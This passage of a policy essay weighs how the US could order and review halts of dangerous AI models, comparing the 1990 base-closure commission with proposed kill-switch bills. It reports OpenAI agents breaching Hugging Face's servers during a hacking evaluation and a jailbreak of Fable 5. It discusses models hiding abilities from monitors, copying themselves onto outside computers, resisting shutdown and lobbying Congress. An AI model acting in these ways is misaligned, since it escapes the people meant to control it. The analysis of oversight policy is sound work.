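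Microsoft traced its failure to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July, and the FAA traced its own to equipment that had flooded an old network with data. On November 14, when investigators had not yet found the root cause, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said he had "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). Four days later Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes. He said they were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (The Korea Times, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026).

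Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin agreed that the failures were unrelated and said he was 98% certain that they were not a cyberattack. In the same television interview, he repeated a theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry that AI programs were rewriting code faster than older systems could handle. The Hindustan Times reported this under the headline *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), which sounds like an official finding.

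Not everyone accepted the official account. A Republican senator said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history (Protos, *A bad week for critical infrastructure*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report by December 1. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, was less concerned with the cause and warned that mostly harmless failures like these could one day become a disaster (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

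Protos also lists several large failures earlier in 2026, including another Microsoft outage in August. If such failures are that common, a cluster in one week is less surprising. Reporters were also probably looking for more cases after the flights stopped.

AI may still have contributed to the outages without attacking anything. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* that companies were using AI to find bugs and then breaking their own systems by installing the fixes too quickly. Two unnamed people gave a similar explanation for most of the outages, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Clayton said that companies were installing fixes and upgrades at an increasing rate. So the rush to repair software could have caused the failures even if they were separate,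 as officials said. In that case a shutdown order would be useless or even harmful, because no single model would be responsible and companies would lose a tool for finding dangerous bugs.

An AI emergency procedure would need a way to decide that there is no emergency. In November, officials decided within six days that there was none, and they may well have been right. But they were defending their own handling of the crisis, and President Trump had already called the situation "fine". Schumer was in effect asking for someone to check the government's account the way the base-closure commission checked the Pentagon's list.

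### Comparing the speeds

In the next table, each period runs from the starting point in the second column.

| Case | Starting point | First response | Later decision or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base closures, 2005 | Secretary's list, May 13 | Commission reports after 118 days | President approves after 125 days; Congress's review ends after about six months |
| June order | Lutnick's letter, June 12 | Anthropic switches off both products the same day | Partial exemption after 14 days; controls end after 18 |
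| July breach | Attack begins, July 11 | OpenAI moves to contain its agents after 9 days | METR and Redwood report after 46 days |
| November outages | Microsoft failure, November 12 | FAA stops flights after 1 day | Clayton calls the failures separate after 6 days |

If the June case had followed the 2005 calendar, starting from Lutnick's letter instead of the Secretary's list, the President would have decided on October 15 and Congress would have finished in mid-December. Even Congress's 45-day review alone would have run until July 27, almost four weeks after the controls ended. The 15-day limit that Congress set for the second half of the bank rescue would have expired on June 27. A vote by then could have come just before Lutnick lifted the controls, but only if members had already agreed on the rules and had the evidence.

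These emergencies involved several decisions, some of which had to be made within hours, so the comparison is less damaging to the base-closure procedure than it looks. The FAA's engineers blocked two sites that were sending faulty data before they knew which equipment had failed, and five days after the flights stopped, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy still did not know the precise cause. An official facing a dangerous model would also have to contain the problem before it could be explained, by cutting the model's connections or suspending access, and make sure that nobody deleted the records. No commission could meet in time for that, and nothing in the 1990 Act would help.

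Other decisions can wait for days or weeks. Lutnick took two weeks to decide who could use Mythos 5 again and another four days to lift the remaining controls. OpenAI's agents had stopped attacking before anyone identified them, so there was time to consider when similar tests could safely resume. If its staff were already in place, a commission could decide whether to extend a restriction, apply it to other developers or end it.

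The longer a restriction lasts, the better the evidence for it has to be. Suppose that each day of suspension does 1 unit of harm, and that a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm, all of which a suspension would prevent. A three-day suspension then prevents more harm than it does, on average, if there is more than a 6% chance that the danger is real, but a 30-day suspension requires more than a 60% chance. Officials could reasonably suspend a model for a few days on a thin report like Amazon's, but they would need much stronger evidence to continue.

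Congress could write this into law by making the first order expire after, say, 14 days unless a commission extended it. That would have limited Lutnick's bargaining power, since he could not have kept Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic agreed to his terms. But a developer that expected the order to expire would have an incentive to delay handing over its data, so the law would need to pause the countdown while records were missing.

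The decision to widen a restriction is the one most like choosing which bases to close. Anthropic argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied to every developer. Its tests also suggested that if Amazon's findings justified an order against Fable 5, several competing products deserved one too. A commission could have run the same test on all of them and proposed a single list, which would have protected Anthropic from unequal treatment and given each developer less reason to seek a private exemption.

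But such a list needs a common measure (condition 5), and in June nobody had one for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and officials could adopt them before the next emergency. Because the scale could be used to restrict the companies drafting it, someone else would have to set the score that triggers an order.

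### Who could propose a halt

The Defense Department could produce a list of bases to close because it held the records and wanted the savings. No federal body is in that position with AI.

The Commerce Department comes closest, because it has already issued an order and employs the government's model testers. But its powers mainly concern foreign access, and it does not hold the companies' records. It also seems to have other priorities. S&P Global reports that BIS was seeking $301 million to enforce export controls, while CAISI has $10 million a year for all its work. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation would make the country safer.

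Homeland Security could warn the public and coordinate a response, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give its Secretary a role in shutdown orders. But in November, Mullin mainly proposed that companies tell customers before installing large software fixes. "We're not pressuring the industry to do it," he said. On television, he also gave the public two different accounts of whether AI was involved.

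The intelligence agencies have the best information about foreign attackers, and Clayton already has a wider role. On October 4 Trump put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named using the President's preferred term for AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also examine how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better under existing law. But its stated task is to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high". The Defense Department stood to gain from closing bases, whereas Clayton would have to propose an AI halt while under instructions to keep the country ahead. He also reports on AI to Trump, who has repeatedly called warnings about it a "hoax", according to Hindustan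 Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Much of the intelligence agencies' evidence is also secret. The base-closure commission could question an admiral in public about his figures, but members of Congress who doubted a secret assessment would have to rely on Clayton or on colleagues who had seen it.

### Who could check the evidence

CAISI is the obvious candidate to serve as the commission's staff. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) describes how its scientists test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Under the President's June order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary, but Kessler's remark about his "tools" gives them a reason to cooperate. CAISI can report what it finds, but others decide whether to restrict a model, much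 as the base-closure commission's analysts left the votes to the commissioners.

The center is very small. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If each specialist cost $250,000, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that such experts are hard to recruit because they can earn much more at private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to make CAISI permanent, thinks it needs about $100 million a year.

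It has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns lost the director's job in April, within days of taking it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that this happened after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been acting director since then. The administration has renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

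More seriously for condition 6, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some people think a closer connection might bring the center more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Base-closure staff earned trust by publishing their data and letting auditors criticize it, which CAISI cannot do if its reports stay private.

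Even so, people who disagree about much else have been willing to rely on CAISI. A House committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more support. Kessler cited CAISI as the government's source of expertise on the June order, and Anthropic defended itself by reporting that CAISI's researchers had found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This shared reliance is probably the best existing basis for a judge that both sides accept. But CAISI has not yet shown that it can keep that support after a finding that badly hurts one side, and much of the goodwill dates from before the reports about the White House.

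Outside evaluators are more independent of the President but less independent of the companies. METR and Redwood investigated the July breach, and Britain's institute tested Fable 5 within hours of getting access. In the White House accord of September 29, companies agreed to work with independent auditors, but the accord is voluntary. Unless a law gives evaluators a right of access, a developer that dislikes their report can refuse to let them in next time.

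Staffing creates a similar difficulty inside government. An AI commission could apply the 1990 Act's limits on Defense Department staff to people from AI developers, but most people who understand frontier models have worked for one. Removing everyone who has, as the White House did with Burns, would leave few experts. Anthropic has offered to provide engineers to work alongside the government's evaluators, as well as computers for the evaluators' tests. This would ease the shortage but make the evaluators depend on a company they were judging. A narrower rule might bar specialists from cases involving a recent employer or its direct competitors, but there are so few frontier developers that this could exclude most specialists from every case.

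## What the AI bills propose, and whether President and Congress agree

Congress could specify by law who may order an AI system to stop and what evidence they need. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid a class of systems in advance.

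### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. A draft of the bill dated ten days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

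The bill covers an AI system that a company offers to others if it meets two thresholds. The computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot switch them off.

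Read strictly, the revenue test would exempt new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025 and the bill would not have covered it that summer. The Secretary could close this gap, because the bill requires him to update the definitions every year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, he would make the updates through CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

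The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. He would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but neither could stop him. The draft lists four types of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
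- a system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second includes a number. The bill's examples of lost control are serious, such as a system getting unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but the definition sets no minimum level of harm. An agent that tidies away files after being told to leave them alone has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill does require the Secretary to respond proportionately, which limits what he can do about a trivial incident.

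An order would go to the company responsible for the system. The bill gives the Secretary no power to halt a whole class of models, so stopping five developers would take five separate findings. A company under an order would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users, and confirm that it had obeyed. The Secretary would then check compliance and send Congress a report, but Congress would not vote.

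The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while he considered the request. If he did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might be unable to check the Secretary's reasons the way they checked the base-closure commission's figures.

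Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If the Secretary ordered Anthropic to withdraw all its models, the company would lose about $5.6 billion in a month by obeying and owe at most $600 million in fines by refusing. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably a stronger threat than the fines.

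### Why the July breach might not count

In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsors claim that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face breach and the June order against Anthropic. The bill's text does not clearly cover either incident.

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). One of the models involved was also unreleased, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

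The government could reasonably reply that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a structured test that went wrong. Congress could avoid this dispute by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test.

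Under the bill, the Secretary can give orders only after an incident. There was none in June, since nobody had reported that Fable 5 had escaped control or hurt anyone. The bill does mention responses to a "credible risk" of an incident, but only as something the Secretary should consider when he writes the rules on what companies must be able to do.

The reporting deadline would not have helped in July either. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public.

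Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has a broader objection. He told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and Giella reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. Events in July partly support his view, because OpenAI could stop its agents as soon as it had identified them. But better monitoring would not settle who decides when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act, which is what the government accused Anthropic of in June.

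### The other three proposals

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on September 16 to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it, so the government would need no legal trigger.

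Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and warned that an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected it as another delay. The cost and revenue tests in the Kill Switch Act would address much of Paul's complaint, since they exclude nearly every company that makes medical software. But he also thought it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told the same outlet that his party did not want to do anything.

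The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is more detailed and has more sponsors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Crowell & Moring, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

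This power fits both summer cases better. The Secretary could act before any harm and could stop a model that a company was only using internally. A loss of control would count as a "critical safety incident" even if it happened during a test. That definition would also have given Anthropic a defense in June, because help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". Anthropic had found that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do.

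The bill is weaker on condition 5, which calls for a narrow choice on a common measure. Licensed outside assessors, who must show that they are independent of the industry, would judge whether the largest developers keep risks at an acceptable level. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Assessors who disagreed as widely as FRI's worried and skeptical forecasters could accept all the same test results for a model and still reach opposite verdicts.

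Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Crowell & Moring say it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the plan the sponsors announced as a permanent ban on both developing and deploying superintelligence. The ban's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. AI models already help with AI research, and OpenAI's agents entered a secured system in July, so current products could fall under the ban unless a system has to meet every criterion.

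| Bill | What would trigger action | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company's own judgment | The company | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Trahan is rewriting it |
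| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system that meets the definition | Congress in advance, then a new agency | Introduced in both chambers |

The Kill Switch Act contains no commission, no package closed to amendment, and no rule that a package takes effect unless Congress disapproves it. The published summaries of the other three bills describe none of these features. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to making restriction the result of inaction, because any delay in setting up the agency would prolong the pause.

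### President and Congress after the election

From January 2027 the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on January 3. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy or Sanders proposals, or on a safety bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican.

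President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost Congress. On September 14 he wrote that the regulation AI leaders were asking for could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Neither statement specifically rules out a kill switch, and his Commerce Department had already forced two models off the market. Giella suggests Trump may have to reconsider his AI strategy because AI is one of the few subjects on which some Republicans agree with Democrats.

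Trump's preferred alternative is the accord he signed in September with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Associated Press reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it allows for future regulation. Congress could write the auditing promise into law, and the companies would find it awkward to object. But Trump can also cite the accord to argue that no law is needed, and because it is voluntary, it cannot force a company to stop a model.

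Even if every Democrat supported a bill, its backers would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. If he were willing to sign it, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster.

Several Republicans support limits on AI, but different ones. Moran wants a federal shutdown power, Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, and Mike Lawler of New York has a bill with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer on standards for tracking AI agents. Moran also helps lead a new House caucus of more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to use contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what caused an AI failure and advise Congress quickly. That could help members judge an emergency order, although the industry contacts might work for the company involved.

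Larger coalitions exist on related subjects. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that changes federal permitting and protects households from data centers' electricity costs. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both want chip restrictions in the annual defense bill. These would reduce Nvidia's sales, which shows that both parties will sometimes support a policy that hurts a powerful company. But the restrictions are aimed at China, and Johnson has said that Congress can't rush AI legislation in general.

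Many Democrats have also complained about how the administration used its power over AI in the summer. In August five Democratic senators called its oversight of frontier models unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Yet Lieu's bill would give a new emergency power to the Secretary, a member of the same administration. An AI equivalent of the 1990 base-closure commission would let someone outside the administration review the Secretary's finding.

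Democrats disagree about how far to go. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal process for testing models. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. One committee would have to assemble any package and keep the others from adding exceptions, as Les Aspin and Sam Nunn did for base closure in 1988.

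### State laws as part of a bargain

The bills' supporters also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that an outline Trahan released on November 19 would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not yet accepted her changes. Lieu says he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

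A ceiling is one of the few things Congress can offer the developers. A company that expects dozens of different state laws might accept a federal shutdown power in exchange for a single set of rules. An all-or-nothing vote could protect that deal, because neither side could remove the half it disliked. Base-closure packages, by contrast, combined many members' losses and did not need to offer anyone a separate benefit. Trahan's new version would give the companies less to gain, so the deal looked less likely in December than it had in July.

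### What a disapproval default would do under each kind of President

If Congress copied the base-closure Act to create a commission that recommends AI restrictions, a President who opposed restrictions could withhold nominations or approval and end the procedure before the default applied. The Democratic majorities expected in January would be too small to overrule him.

Congress could drop the requirement that Trump approve the list, so that it took effect unless both chambers passed a resolution against it and he signed the resolution. Trump does not have the majorities he would need to block the list, so the restrictions would stand. This version would constrain him much more than the original base-closure procedure constrained any President. But his appointees would still have to enforce the list, the courts might object to a commission giving orders he had not approved, and he could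 veto the law that created the procedure.

A President who favored restrictions could veto attempts to end a halt and keep it in place with the support of 34 senators, much as Trump used his veto to keep the border emergency going in 2019. That would protect a necessary halt from lobbying, but it would also let a President use a weak report to punish a company he disliked.

Congress could make the procedure fairer by having it start on January 20, 2029, when the next President takes office. Members of both parties would then choose the rules without knowing which side would use them. This resembles condition 4, except that members wouldn't know who would be in charge, while the likely losers would be as obvious as before. Trump would also have less reason to veto a procedure that began after his term. But the country would have only its existing powers for two years, and judging by recent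 experience, there could be several emergencies in that time.

### Three ways to control a 30-day halt

In this invented case, two developers report in the same week that a model has copied itself onto outside computers without permission. Five companies sell models of the same type. The President wants all five to suspend them for 30 days. The country loses 1 unit for each day of the halt and, if the danger is real, 3 units for each day without one.

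A halt imposed through a base-closure list would start slowly, even if the process were much faster than the original. If the commission took ten days to define the class of models and the President took five to approve the list, the halt would begin on day 16. Congress could review the halt while it was in effect, but could not exempt one of the five companies.

Congress could instead let the President order the halt immediately, but have it expire after seven days unless both chambers approved it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies a similar rule to military action, with a 60-day limit. If Congress doesn't vote, the halt ends under this rule, whereas it would continue under a rule that required Congress to disapprove it.

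Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a third design in his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*. Writing after the September 11 attacks, he feared that politicians would keep renewing emergency powers long after the need had passed. Under his scheme, a President could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. He also wanted the opposition party to control the committees overseeing the emergency, so that members would not have to rely on the government's account when they voted.

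Ackerman's periods are too long for a 30-day halt, so suppose the President can act alone for six days and Congress votes on whether to continue the halt at the end of days 6, 14 and 22. If every member votes, continuing it takes 218 representatives and 51 senators the first time, 261 and 60 the second, and 305 and 70 the third. The incoming Democrats could win the first vote alone. On the second, they would fall two votes short in the House and four short in the Senate, so a halt that only they supported would end after day 14.

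The table shows the losses over the first 30 days, if the President is willing to act.

| Design | Days halted | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-closure list | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Immediate order that Congress approves | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Immediate order that lapses | 7 | 76 | 7 |
| Rising majorities, Democrats alone in favor | 14 | 62 | 14 |
| Rising majorities, broad support | 30 | 30 | 30 |

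The base-closure list risks both responding too late to a real danger and prolonging a halt after a false alarm. It does nothing for the first 15 days, and its halt would then run until day 45. If new evidence showed on day 20 that there had been no danger, Congress could end the halt over the President's objection only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the halt ran its full length, the false alarm would have caused a 30-day halt.

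With an immediate order, the main risk is that Congress fails to act against a real danger. Unless the law guarantees a vote, 41 senators could let the order lapse by refusing to end debate. The order could also lapse while the House is away. In September 2026, members were about to leave until after the November election, so a seven-day order issued on September 21 would have expired long before they were due back. If the law paused the deadline during breaks, as the base-closure Act did, the President could have kept a halt in place for six weeks without approval. Congress would need a rule for recalling members quickly, along with the base-closure Act's limits on debate and committee delay.

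Ackerman's scheme makes a long needless halt unlikely, but it risks ending a necessary one. By the third vote, 131 representatives or 31 senators could end the halt. With a base-closure list, 146 representatives or 34 senators could preserve it by sustaining the President's veto. A company or an AI system trying to persuade Congress to end a halt would therefore have a much easier task under Ackerman's scheme, and would have to win over fewer members at each vote.

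There is still a good argument for making the halt harder to extend over time. Each extra day is justified only if the chance of real danger is above one in three, and after two weeks investigators should have better evidence of whether it is. But Ackerman's rule requires more votes, which are a poor substitute for evidence if the parties have already taken sides. Strong evidence might not persuade the last few Republicans, while a frightened Congress might give 70% support to a halt based on a rumor.

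These results also depend on the harm occurring at a steady rate. If a runaway model did most of its damage in the first two days, the President's power to act immediately would matter more than any later vote.

### A menu agreed in advance

Congress could make these votes easier by settling in calm times which events lead to which measures. A commission could draw up the menu, and Congress could accept or reject all of it. During an emergency, officials would then only have to establish which event had happened. An invented menu might look like this:

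| Event | Measure |
|---|---|
| A model copies itself onto outside computers without permission | Its developer suspends it for 14 days |
| Models from two developers do this within 60 days | All developers suspend models of that type for 30 days |
| A model's unintended behavior causes $100 million in damage | Its developer withdraws it until outside testers clear a repaired version |

The existing bills contain much of the material for a package. The Kill Switch Act lists milder steps than a shutdown, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version. The two bills that would let the government order a shutdown measure harm in similar ways. Lieu's threshold is 10 deaths or $100 million, while Obernolte's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. Members can compromise between numbers like these, and a package could stop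 them from reopening the compromise to help a particular company.

Warning signs are harder to agree on, because people who accept that an event happened may still disagree about what it means. A commission member who expects a listed event never to happen has little reason to oppose the menu, but one who thinks models will copy themselves often and harmlessly would expect a series of pointless suspensions and vote against it. Before a package vote, the commission would therefore have to persuade skeptics that the chosen events were serious as well as rare.

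A menu would also go out of date. If the price of computing halved, a system that now costs $150 million to train would cost $75 million and fall below the Kill Switch Act's threshold. The Secretary could correct this in his yearly update, but under the FRONTIER Act officials can only raise the thresholds. A commission could propose a new menu every year or two under the same all-or-nothing rule, though each revision would give developers another chance to lobby. A new danger might appear between revisions, so officials would still need a short-term emergency power for events not on the menu.

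With those limits, a menu could narrow the choice enough for a package vote on temporary measures tied to events that investigators can confirm. It would be less useful for a halt based on a general fear that AI is advancing too fast, because no single event would settle whether to start or end the halt. The menu would also need Trump's signature or the votes of those 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The executives who signed his accord might help win them over if the menu set firm time limits and made their competitors stop too.
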